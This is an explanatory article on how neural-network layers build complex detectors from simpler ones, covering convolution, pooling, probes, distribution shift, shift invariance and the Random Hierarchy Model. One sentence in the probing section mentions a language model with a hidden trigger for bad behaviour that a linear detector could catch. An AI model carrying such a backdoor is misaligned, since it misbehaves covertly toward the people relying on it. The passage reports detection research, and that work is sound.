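# Hierarchical feature learning: how higher layers build on lower-layer detections, and what makes them readable or brittle

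## What features, layers and distribution shift are

Hierarchical feature learning is the process by which a deep neural network builds detectors for complicated things out of detectors for simpler ones. For example, InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and has a unit partway through its layers that responds to cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that this unit draws on detectors for windows at the top of the image patch it covers and for wheels at the bottom.

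The car unit's only input is the output of earlier units, such as how strongly they detect wheels or windows in each part of the image. Those units in turn depend on still earlier ones, and only the lowest units take in the pixel colours directly. If the lower units miss the wheels, the car unit cannot recover them from the image.

This arrangement raises two questions. When can people understand the intermediate features? And when do those features fail?

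### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron (or unit) is a small calculation. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products plus one more number, the bias. A function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation.

Suppose a car neuron has a weight of 1 on a wheel detector, 0.8 on a window detector and −1 on a fur detector, and a bias of −2. Because of the bias, the neuron fires only when its weighted inputs total more than 2. A patch with a wheel activation of 2, a window activation of 1.5 and no fur gives 2 + 1.2 − 2 = 1.2, so the neuron fires. The wheel alone gives zero, and the window alone gives −0.8, which ReLU turns into zero. The negative weight lets fur stop the neuron from firing even when the wheel and window are both present. A fur activation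 of 1.5 lowers the total from 1.2 to −0.3, which ReLU also turns into zero.

A layer is a set of neurons that all work from the activations of the layer before. In one line:

h_l = ReLU(W_l h_(l−1) + b_l)

Here h_(l−1) is the list of activations from the layer below, and h_l is the new list. W_l is a table of weights with one row for each neuron in layer l, b_l is the list of their biases, and ReLU acts on each entry separately. h_0 is the input, which for an image is the red, green and blue values of every pixel. Image networks also run the same detectors at every position, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes. This operation is called convolution. Language models contain blocks of nearly the same form, with a second table of weights after the ReLU or a similar function.

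Without the ReLU, a stack of layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't. If we ignore the biases, two layers would compute W_2(W_1 h_0), which equals (W_2 W_1)h_0, a single layer with the weight matrix W_2 W_1.

Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from random ones, runs labelled examples through the network and scores the answers with a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight w, how the loss L would change if w rose slightly, and moves w a small step the other way:

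w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η is the step size. After very many such steps over ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, the network classifies well. Nothing in the procedure specifies that a layer in the middle should contain window detectors.

### Features and detections

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a wheel. A detection is the feature's value for a particular input and, in an image, at a particular place. In the simplest case, one neuron represents the feature, and its activation is the detection. In other cases, the feature is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 times one activation plus 0.8 times another. Researchers need directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and because a layer can represent more features than it has neurons by letting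 the features overlap (superposition).

What counts as a feature is less settled. Olah and colleagues include any function that assigns a number to the input, and reserve the phrase "meaningful feature" for one that responds to something people can put into words, like a curve or a floppy ear. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. A feature's activation must both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect what the model does with that concept. Prediction is much easier to demonstrate than causal effect.

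Researchers also disagree about whether meaningful features are the norm. Olah and colleagues believe they are, after what they describe as thousands of hours of looking at neurons, but they acknowledge that many others are deeply sceptical. They think part of the problem is a lack of words for the difference between an object detector and a detector for a texture that tends to appear with the object. For example, a neuron that responds to glossy painted metal would fire on nearly every car in an ordinary photo collection, so it would look like a car detector. Telling the two apart requires pictures that show one without the other, such as a pencil drawing of a car.

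### What a linear probe can and cannot show

A linear probe tests what a layer holds without anyone having to interpret its neurons. The researcher freezes the network, records one layer's activations on many labelled inputs, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from those activations alone:

ŷ = softmax(W h_l + b)

Here, W and b are the probe's parameters, and softmax turns its scores into probabilities. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers because they take a reading at every layer without changing the network.

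Alain and Bengio's linear probes of ResNet-50, an image classifier 50 layers deep, are the usual illustration. The probes predicted each image's ImageNet category. Their error was 99% on raw pixels and 94% after the first block of layers, then fell almost without interruption to 31% after the last block. Training does not directly optimize earlier layers for linear readability, because the loss is computed from the final output, and Alain and Bengio regard any such readability as a by-product.

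People often take such results to show that higher layers are more abstract. Alain and Bengio call this a general intuition that many researchers share, but it is best treated as a claim to test in each network. The ResNet-50 readings support one version of it, that the category gets easier to read off with depth. They don't test the stronger version, in which layers progress from edges to parts to whole objects, because a probe would score just as well on a rich enough set of textures.

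A higher layer can make the label easier to read, but it cannot contain more information about the label than the pixels did, because each layer works only from the one below. This follows from the data processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by printing a photograph of a lion next to a page of the raw numbers from an image file. The numbers contain more information, but a person could recognize the danger only from the photograph.

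A powerful enough decoder can recover objects from the retina's signals, but this does not show that the retina recognises objects, because the decoder may have done the recognising. Neuroscientists call this mistake "decoding from the retina", a phrase *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) borrows. To avoid the same mistake with neural networks, some researchers prefer simple, linear probes. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a field still split between those who want the simplest probe, so that its success can be credited to the layer, and those who want the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates the information in the layer.

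Even a linear probe's score needs a point of comparison. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of a small network for handwritten digits cut the probe error from 8% to 2% with random weights, before any training. Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), therefore recommends baselines and controls. One control trains the probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise. If the probe does nearly as well on those as on the real property, the score reflects the probe rather than the network.

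All this concerns whether information is available in a layer, not whether the network uses it, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established. The clearest case is *Amnesic Probing* (2020), in which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property on BERT's activations, deleted the direction the probe had found, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common answer. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words.

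| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Always guessing the most common answer would score 59% on phrase starts, so the probe had found real information about them. Deleting that information did not lower BERT's accuracy, but deleting part of speech cut it by a third. In a second version of the test, which hid the word BERT had to predict, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT processes phrase boundaries in earlier layers and that what remains at the top is left over from that processing.

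The removal test also has limits. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged performance does not prove the removed information was unused, since the network may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another route. Nor does a low probe score prove that information is absent. For some purposes, though, it is enough to know that the information is available. Barez and colleagues cite a language model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, where a simple linear detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. That is enough for a warning system, but it does not explain why the model misbehaves.

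### Distribution shift and adversarial examples

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The three kinds that matter most for image features are corrupted images, changes of style, and cues that stop predicting the label.

Corruptions such as fog, motion blur, sensor noise and heavy file compression degrade a picture but leave the object in it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by applying 15 corruptions, at five severities each, to ImageNet photographs. On clean photographs, ResNet-50 got 23.9% wrong and AlexNet, a network from 2012, got 43.5% wrong, so ResNet-50 made about 55% as many errors. On the corrupted photographs, its lead was much smaller, with about 77% as many errors as AlexNet, averaged over the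 corruption types.

A change of style, such as from photograph to sketch, alters how an object is depicted but not what the object is. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketch-like images in ImageNet's categories, to test this kind of shift. A sketched car keeps its wheels and windows but loses its gloss, so it could help distinguish a feature that detects cars from one that detects glossy metal.

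Whether an image counts as shifted depends on what the model was trained on. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that blur and noise are no longer a shift for models trained on images scraped from the web, because many of those images are blurred or noisy. They designed six stranger distortions, including objects rebuilt as mosaics of other photographs, and tested both models and 19 people on them. The models' average accuracy was well below their average on ImageNet-C, but the best models matched or beat the best people.

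Similarly, much of CLIP's apparent robustness to style came from having had those styles in its training data. CLIP is a model that learns to match images with captions, and it had done well on sketches and paintings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained one version on 57 million natural images, nearly all photographs, and another on a random web sample of the same size, which included drawings and paintings. On cleaned test sets of such renditions, the natural-image version scored 17.8% and the mixed version 39.6%. The natural-image version did better on natural images, with 39.7% against 37.0%, so it was not simply a worse model.

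The remaining kind of shift involves a spurious cue, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Wang and colleagues give the example of tortoises and sea turtles. People photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a classifier can do well by using the background and ignoring the shell. In a picture of a tortoise in the sea, the correct label is still "tortoise", but the background no longer predicts it. With cars, the obvious candidate for a spurious cue would be the road. Researchers who want to control the link between background and label can use the Waterbirds dataset, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), whose published scripts let them change the backgrounds and the relative sizes of the groups.

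Adversarial examples are a different thing. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that the model errs while a person would not. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast in terms of what each test measures. Let f be the classifier, x an image and y its correct label. Robustness to corruption is an average, the accuracy to expect when a corruption c comes along with roughly its real-world frequency:

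E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Adversarial robustness is a worst case, the lowest accuracy that any added change δ can bring about while its size stays under a small budget b:

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Fog in an image does not depend on which classifier is used, whereas an attacker finds an adversarial change by searching for one that fools a particular classifier. Such changes occasionally also fool other classifiers whose workings the attacker cannot inspect.

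## How one layer computes its detections from the layer below

In the layer formula, every neuron takes input from every activation in the layer below. This would be wasteful for photographs, because a wheel can appear anywhere and the network would have to learn a separate wheel detector for each place. It would also be brittle, because the exact position of the wheels varies from car to car. Convolution removes the need for separate detectors, and image networks reduce the brittleness by keeping only a coarse record of where each detection occurred. Both ideas are older than deep learning, and researchers are still trying to remove the side effects of the coarse record.

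### From Pandemonium to convolutional networks

Selfridge's *Pandemonium* (1959) proposed a pattern recogniser made of many simple units, called demons, that work in parallel. To read letters, feature demons respond to simple shapes such as a long straight line or a curve. In the layer above, each letter has a cognitive demon whose signal grows as more of that letter's features are present, and a decision demon picks the strongest signal. An R with a faint leg would come out as a P, because the two letters share their other features. The system learns by changing the weights between features and letters when it picks the wrong letter. Selfridge argued that "quasi-independent modules" are easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact at once.

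In Pandemonium, detectors for whole patterns already used the outputs of detectors for parts. The model left open how to extract the features and what to do when they move. An H turned on its side has two long horizontal lines instead of two vertical ones, so it would need its own detector, or "demon".

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. A simple cell responds to a line or edge with a particular orientation at a particular place, while a complex cell responds to that orientation anywhere in a small area. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell does this by pooling the signals of simple cells that share an orientation but differ in position. Fukushima (1980) wrote in *Neocognitron* that cells in higher stages of the resulting hierarchy tend to prefer more complicated features, cover a larger area and depend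 less on exact position. He knew the model was not entirely right, because some complex cells receive signals that bypass the simple cells, but he thought it captured the main flow of information.

The neocognitron was Fukushima's attempt to build such a hierarchy as a working network. It alternates layers of two kinds of cell, S-cells and C-cells. S-cells detect features. All the S-cells in one "plane" have the same weights at different positions, so when the feature moves, a neighbouring cell in the plane responds. C-cells tolerate shifts because each takes input from a small patch of one S-plane through fixed weights and responds strongly if at least one S-cell in the patch does.

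Fukushima uses the letter A to explain the effect. Three planes in the first stage detect its peak and the two places where the crossbar meets the legs. An S-cell in the second stage responds when those three features appear in roughly the right arrangement. It stops responding if the arrangement changes too much or if unwanted features, such as loose line ends, are present.

The network learned without labels. For each image, training increased the weights on the active inputs of the S-cell with the strongest output in its neighbourhood, and gave every other cell in its plane the same increase. Fukushima simulated a version with a 16 × 16 input, three pairs of S- and C-layers and 24 planes per layer, and showed it the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each, at random positions. Afterwards each digit activated a single C-cell in the top layer, wherever the digit was, and the network still recognised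 digits with moderate distortion or noise. It could also learn all ten digits, but only with careful tuning, and small changes to the settings upset the result. Fukushima suspected that 24 planes were too few, but his computer did not have enough memory to test more.

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues kept the shared weights but trained their network to read handwritten zip codes from labelled examples. They used gradient descent, with backpropagation computing the gradients layer by layer from the top down. A shared weight acts at many positions, so its gradient is the sum of its effects at all of them. This training changes each detector to reduce errors in the final answer, whereas Fukushima's rule strengthens a detector because it already responds more than its neighbours.

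### A convolution, step by step

Suppose the layer below has 64 feature maps. A neuron in the next layer has a 3 × 3 grid of weights for each map, which makes 576 weights, plus one bias. At a given position it multiplies the 576 detections under its grids by the weights, adds the products and the bias, and applies ReLU. The result is one entry in a new feature map. The grids then slide along by one position, and the same weights produce the next entry:

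new_k(x, y) = ReLU( b_k + Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j w_k(c, i, j) · old_c(x + i, y + j) )

Here k labels the new feature, c runs over the 64 maps below, and i and j run from −1 to 1 over the grid. A layer with 128 new features has 128 × 577 = 73,856 adjustable numbers, however large the image is. Where a grid extends past the border, the layer usually fills the missing places with zeros (padding).

Because the sum runs over all the maps and each place in the grid has its own weight, a car neuron can require the windows to be above the wheels.

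Suppose a neuron reads a single greyscale map, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its grid of weights has 1/3 across the top row, 0 across the middle and −1/3 across the bottom, and it has no bias. Where the top row of the map is white and the bottom row is black, the weighted sum is 1. On an even surface, the two rows cancel and the sum is 0. Where the top is black and the bottom is white, the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron therefore detects horizontal edges whose bright side is on top, and detecting the opposite kind takes a second neuron.

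### Pooling, stride and receptive fields

Stride is how far the grid moves at each step. With a stride of 2, the layer computes values at only every second position in each direction, so the new map has a quarter as many entries. Pooling summarises a small window of one map by its average or maximum, without learned weights. The common form takes the maximum of each 2 × 2 window, with a stride of 2. Its output, like a C-cell's, shows that the feature occurred somewhere in the window.

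Both operations save memory and computation, and they also widen the receptive field, the region of the input that can affect a neuron. Its width in pixels follows a simple rule:

r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) × (s_1 × s_2 × … × s_(l−1))

where k_l is the width of the grid or window in layer l, the s terms are the strides of the earlier layers, and r_0 = 1, a single pixel. The product of strides is the distance in pixels between neighbouring entries in the map that layer l reads. For a small stack:

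- 3 × 3 convolution, stride 1: 1 + 2 × 1 = 3
- 2 × 2 pooling, stride 2: 3 + 1 × 1 = 4
- 3 × 3 convolution: 4 + 2 × 2 = 8

If the pooling had moved in steps of 1, the last figure would be 6. The gap widens quickly with depth. VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, has thirteen 3 × 3 convolutions and five poolings of this kind. Its receptive field after the last pooling is 212 pixels wide, nearly the full width of its 224-pixel input. With every stride set to 1, it would be only 32 pixels wide. The rule gives the largest area that can affect a neuron, but depending on the learned weights, much of that area may have little or no effect.

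### A corner detector and its threshold

A neuron that detects corners might have a weight of 1 on a horizontal-edge detection, a weight of 1 on a vertical-edge detection, and a bias of −1.5. When both edges are at full strength, it outputs 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. When only one is, the total is −0.5 and ReLU makes the output zero, which is correct because a corner needs both edges.

Blurring the image so that the white row in the edge example fades to 0.85 and the black row lightens to 0.15 reduces the edge detection by 30%, from 1 to 0.7. If both edges weaken this much, the corner neuron's total is 0.7 + 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.1, so it outputs nothing.

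A bias of −0.5 would turn the neuron into one that adds up evidence and needs less of it:

| Input to the corner neuron | Horizontal | Vertical | Output, bias −1.5 | Output, bias −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp corner | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Slightly blurred corner | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Blurred corner | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Single edge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The more tolerant neuron still fires on the blurred corner, but it also fires on every strong edge. A bias of −1.2 separates these two inputs, giving 0.2 for the blurred corner and zero for the single edge. But ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so a single edge with a detection of 1.3 would also make this neuron fire.

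Fukushima faced the same conflict in the neocognitron, where one setting controls how selective an S-cell is. He advised choosing it as a compromise between telling similar patterns apart and tolerating distortion. S-cells had an advantage over plain ReLU neurons because their threshold changes with the input. An S-cell fires when its weighted sum exceeds a multiple of the root-mean-square strength of its inputs. For two equal edges the sum is 2 times that strength, whether both detections are 1, 0.7 or 0.1, and for a single edge it is 1.41 times. Setting the multiple at 1.7 would therefore separate the two cases at any contrast. The cell would still miss some corners under motion blur, which can erase the vertical edges and leave the horizontal ones. It would also respond weakly to faint traces that a fixed threshold would ignore.

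### One-pixel shifts

When convolutions use a stride of 1, moving the image one pixel to the right moves each feature map one pixel to the right (equivariance). If the network then averages each final map over all positions, as ResNet-50 does, the averages do not change (invariance), apart from effects at the borders.

Larger strides break this, as Zhang (2019) shows in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* with a row of eight values: 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling with a window and stride of 2 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is first shifted by one place, with the value that falls off one end returning at the other, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, which has twice the average. Zhang explains this by splitting pooling into two operations. The first takes the maximum at every position, giving 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, which shifts along with the input. The second keeps only every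 second value, and this breaks the equivariance because which values are kept depends on the shift. After five poolings with a stride of 2, a network is guaranteed to be equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels in each direction, or one shift in 1,024.

In signal processing, the sampling theorem requires samples at least twice as frequent as the fastest variation in the signal. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, apply it to a part detector that fires only when the part is exactly in the centre of its receptive field, so its feature map is a single sharp spike. With a stride of 2, the spike is kept only if the part is centred on an even pixel. A detector that responds more broadly would lose much less.

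Azulay and Weiss moved 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and counted how often a network's top label changed. Their best-known figure, up to 30%, comes from a demanding test in which they shrank each photograph to about 100 pixels and placed it on a black background. With ordinary crops, like those in training, the label changed 5–6% of the time for two versions of VGG16 and 6% and 14% of the time for two versions of ResNet-50. When they trained classifiers on the early layers of these networks, fewer than 5% of the labels changed, and the rate rose in later layers.

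Training on randomly placed crops teaches a network to ignore small shifts in familiar kinds of picture. In ImageNet, for example, photos of Tibetan terriers tend to be close-ups with the face in the middle. Azulay and Weiss found that sensitivity to a one-pixel shift was near zero for test images that closely resembled training images, but approached 30% for the least typical ones, even with ordinary crops.

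Zhang's remedy is to blur each map slightly before discarding values. In the eight-value example, the two results become [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] and [0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75], which are much closer and have the same average. On ImageNet, blurring made ResNet-50 give two shifted copies of an image the same label up to 2.1 percentage points more often. It also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which Zhang didn't expect because blurring removes information. Average error on corrupted photographs fell from 60.6% to 58.1%.

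In a later version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss tested these networks and found only a small improvement. On shrunken images, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. They attribute this to the step after the blur. Blurring a single detection with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives 4, 4 at one position and 1, 6, 1 at the next. Both add up to 8, so the average stays the same. But a neuron in the layer above with a bias of −5 outputs 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The corner detector had the same problem, with a blur instead of a shift.

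Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, avoid blurring. A stride of 2 in both directions allows four sampling grids, and ordinary networks always use the same one. Their method keeps the grid whose values have the largest sum of squares. When the image moves, the same values land on another grid, and the method selects that grid instead. For wrap-around shifts, in which pixels leaving one side reappear on the other, the label stayed the same 100% of the time on ImageNet, against 80.4% for the ordinary ResNet-18, and accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. This consistency is guaranteed even for an untrained network and for unfamiliar images.

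When a real camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters, whereas a wrapped image reuses the old column on the opposite side. Chaman and Dokmanić tested such camera-like shifts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their ResNet-18 gave consistent labels 95.1% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the ordinary one.

Large training sets have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) shifted the crop of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel. They tested DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned images. They checked whether each photograph kept the same label and whether its nearest neighbour in the network's representation, among 1,300 images of the same class, stayed the same.

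| Changed after a one-pixel shift | ResNet-50 | OpenCLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, random shift | 5.5% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| Label, worst shift | 13.6% | 14.6% | 6.6% |
| Nearest neighbour, random shift | 24.0% | 18.0% | 15.2% |
| Nearest neighbour, worst shift | 53.7% | 43.0% | 37.6% |

Shifman and Weiss's headline result, that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation for about 40% of images, refers to the last row. That test is strict because images of the same class can be nearly tied for nearest neighbour. For someone who only needs the label, DINOv2's 2.4% is more relevant. Shifman and Weiss also offer a fix that needs no retraining. It scores every possible smaller crop of the image with a fixed formula and classifies the crop with the highest score. Two slightly shifted images usually contain the same highest-scoring crop. Even a random formula cut DINOv2's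 worst-shift label changes to 1.3%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

Vision transformers, the type of network behind DINOv2, have the same problem even though they avoid pooling. They first cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that this is the same calculation as a convolution whose grid width and stride both equal the patch width. They redesigned a transformer called XCiT-Small to blur properly at every stage. The new version gave the same label after 99.5% of wrap-around shifts, up from 91.4%, with almost the same accuracy, but training took 487 hours instead of 69.

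A simpler approach leaves the network unchanged. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) runs it four times with the patch grid offset by half a patch in each direction, then averages the outputs. In labelling every pixel of street scenes, this raised the score for overlap with the correct regions from 52.9 to 53.5, but took about four times as long to run. Averaging over four ordinary shifts already gave 53.2, so about half of the small gain did not depend on the choice of offsets.

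### What pooling throws away

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made nearly the opposite complaint, that pooling keeps too little information about position. Both complaints can be true of the same layer. Suppose its windows cover pixels 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. Moving a detection from pixel 3 to pixel 4 doesn't change the output, but moving it from pixel 4 to pixel 5 shifts it to the next window.

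Hinton worried that if higher layers receive only the rough positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, a face detector might accept a face whose parts are in the wrong places. Fukushima had described this tolerance for imprecise positions as a strength. The neocognitron could read distorted writing because it could match the top of a letter at one location and the bottom at another and still treat the two as one letter.

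Capsule networks were Hinton's alternative. A capsule is a group of neurons that represents a part's pose (its position, size and orientation) as well as its presence. The network uses each part's pose to predict the pose of the whole object. In a side view of a car, the left wheel might imply a centre 40 pixels to its right, and the right wheel a centre 40 pixels to its left. The car capsule becomes active if the two predictions coincide, which they wouldn't if the wheels were scattered.

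Ordinary convolutional networks can also check how features are arranged. A single 2 × 2 pooling loses at most one pixel of position in each direction, and the convolution after it has a separate weight for each position in its window. Fukushima's second-stage S-cell for the letter A can therefore reject a badly arranged peak and crossbar. But the loss adds up, and five poolings shrink a 224-pixel-wide image to a 7 × 7 grid. That is fine enough to tell whether a car's windows are above its wheels, but too coarse to measure the distance between two eyes. A lower layer would have to measure that distance and pass the result up as a feature.

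Trained networks can also preserve information about pose by using different features for different poses, as InceptionV1 does with its separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. They can represent absolute position too, which a pure convolution could not do. Chaman and Dokmanić attribute this to padding, which makes the edge of the image look different from its middle.

Modern networks also use less max pooling, so the objection to it applies to less of the network. Zhang counts one max-pooling layer in ResNet-50 and four strided convolutions, which do the rest of the shrinking before the final average. A strided convolution has a separate weight for each position in its grid, so training can influence how much positional information survives. But ResNet-50 still averages each final map over the whole image, which discards any spatial arrangement that no earlier layer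 has turned into a feature.

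## Why training finds useful intermediate features

Pooling and shared weights make a network tolerant of small shifts before any training. But the network has to learn from labelled photographs that a spoked wheel and a hubcap are two versions of the same part.

People often conflate two claims when they explain why training finds useful intermediate features. The first is that a deep network can represent a layered function compactly. For example, the detectors for cars, buses and bicycles can all use the same wheel detector, which needs few weights of its own if it can build on the outputs of curve detectors. The second is that gradient descent can find such a network, starting from random weights and using only labelled examples. The second claim is harder to establish, because a compact solution can exist even if nothing in the data guides training towards it.

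Parity is the task of labeling a row of switches by whether an odd number of them are on. With 16 switches, a network can compute the label in four rounds, first checking whether each pair has an odd number on, then combining the results two at a time until one answer remains. But the labels don't help the network learn the first round. If the switches are set at random, the total is odd half the time, whatever a given pair shows. Even knowing 15 of the switches doesn't help predict the label, because the last one can always reverse it. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, cite parity as a task that gradient-based methods cannot learn efficiently.

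### The Random Hierarchy Model

The second claim is hard to test on photographs because nobody knows the true hierarchy behind them. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore created the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates data with a known hierarchy.

An example starts as a class label, such as "car". The label expands into a group of s high-level features, which the model picks at random from m alternative groups belonging to that class. Each of those features then expands into s lower-level features, again picked from m alternatives of its own. After L rounds the result is a string of symbols, and the string is all that the network receives. Its length is

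d = s^L

Groups that stand for the same higher-level feature are synonyms. In a car version with s = 2, "wheel" might expand into "dark ring, spokes" or "dark ring, hubcap", and the network would have to learn that both mean "wheel". Each level has a vocabulary of v symbols. The expansion rules are drawn at random and then fixed. No group can stand for two different features, so the correct label can always be recovered from the string.

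Suppose there are 10 classes (n_c = 10), 10 symbols per level and 10 synonyms per feature, with s = 2 and L = 3. Each string has 8 symbols. Producing one takes a choice among 10 alternatives for the class, two more for its two features and four more for the features below those. Seven choices give 10^7 strings per class and 10^8 in total. The general formula is

P_max = n_c × m^((d − 1)/(s − 1))

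Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers on data sets of many sizes. They recorded the smallest training set, P*, that brought the test error below a tenth of the error from guessing. Over a range of settings it followed a simple rule:

P* ≈ n_c × m^L

In the example this is 10 × 10^3 = 10,000 strings, or one in 10,000 of those that exist. The formula does not include the vocabulary size v. Sufficiently deep fully connected networks gave similar results.

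| Levels | String length | Possible strings | Examples a deep network needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 10^16 | 100,000 |

Each extra level squares the number of possible strings but only multiplies the deep network's requirement by 10.

Two-layer networks did much worse. The number of examples they needed grew in proportion to P_max, even though Cagnetta and colleagues set them an easier target, an error below 70% of the guessing rate. If the same scaling held for the eight-symbol strings, two-layer networks would need a sizeable fraction of 100 million examples, but the researchers tested them only on four-symbol strings.

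### How counting reveals synonyms

A learner can solve the task by starting with the lowest-level groups. Suppose "dark ring, spokes" and "dark ring, hubcap" both stand for a wheel. The choice between them is random and does not depend on the class, so within each class, such as cars or boats, the two groups appear equally often at a given position. Groups that stand for different features usually have different frequencies, so the learner can find synonyms by counting how often each group occurs with each class. It can then replace every pair with a single symbol, which halves the length of the string, and repeat the process one level up.

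The counts need enough data. In the example, a pair that is uninformative about the class would come from a car 10% of the time. The true share typically differs from this by about a third, to 7% or 13%, say. Among 10,000 training strings, a given pair appears at a given position in a given class about 10 times, and chance alone makes that count vary by about a third, as much as the real differences. With only 1,000 strings, the expected count is 1, and the chance variation is much larger than the real differences.

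In general, the two quantities are roughly:

- real differences between groups: √(m v / m^L)
- variation due to chance: √(n_c m v / P)

They are equal when P = n_c m^L, the number Cagnetta and colleagues found in their experiments. Explicitly clustering the pairs by their frequencies in all ten classes could need only about 3,200 strings instead of 10,000, so gradient descent may not be the most efficient way to use this information.

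But gradient descent does carry out something close to the counting. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a two-layer network that receives only the first group of symbols, which they call μ. After one training step, hidden unit h's response to μ has changed in proportion to

Σ_α a_h(α) × [ N(μ, α)/P − N(μ)/(n_c P) ]

Here N(μ, α) is the number of training strings of class α that begin with μ, and N(μ) is the number across all classes. The term a_h(α) is the unit's fixed random weight on class α. The bracket measures how over-represented μ is in that class. With enough data, synonyms have nearly equal counts, so the unit's responses to them change by nearly the same amount.

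In this analysis, the weight sharing of a convolutional network doesn't lower the number of examples needed. Averaging the counts over all positions reduces random variation. But a pair's association with each class differs from one position to another, so averaging reduces the useful differences by the same factor.

To check whether trained networks really group synonyms together, Cagnetta and colleagues measured their synonymic sensitivity. This compares how much a layer's activations change under two kinds of replacement:

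S = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²

where f gives the layer's activations, x′ is the string x with its groups at one level swapped for synonyms, and y is an unrelated string. A value of 1 means that swapping synonyms disturbs the layer as much as replacing the whole input. A value of 0 means that the swap has no effect.

The second layer's sensitivity to the lowest-level synonyms fell from about 1 to near 0 at roughly P* training examples, the same point at which the test error fell. In a network trained on a three-level hierarchy, invariance to the lowest-level synonym swaps began at the second layer, invariance to the middle-level swaps at the third, and so on, so the layers mirrored the levels of the data. These invariances all appeared at about the same training-set size, so there was no size at which the network had learned the low-level synonyms but not the high-level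 ones.

This is evidence that the layer as a whole is invariant, which is weaker than evidence that it contains a readable wheel neuron. In the one-step analysis, each hidden unit has its own random weights on the classes, so its response mixes many associations. A layer could therefore treat all ten kinds of wheel alike without any single neuron representing "wheel".

### Depth and hierarchy are not enough

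Two further experiments show what the result depends on. In one, Cagnetta and colleagues found that depth helped only when training could change the features. They trained deep networks in the "lazy" regime, where the network is very wide and its weights are scaled so that each one barely moves during training. Such a network fits the labels by learning how to combine the random features it started with. These networks had the right depth, and some had an architecture matched exactly to the hierarchy, but the number of examples they needed still grew exponentially with the length of the string.

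In the other experiment, the networks could learn features but had no starting point in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues kept the hierarchy but chose the rules so that, at every level, each group was equally common in every class. Deep networks then performed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings, particularly when the vocabulary had more than two symbols. The switch task is the smallest example of this kind of problem.

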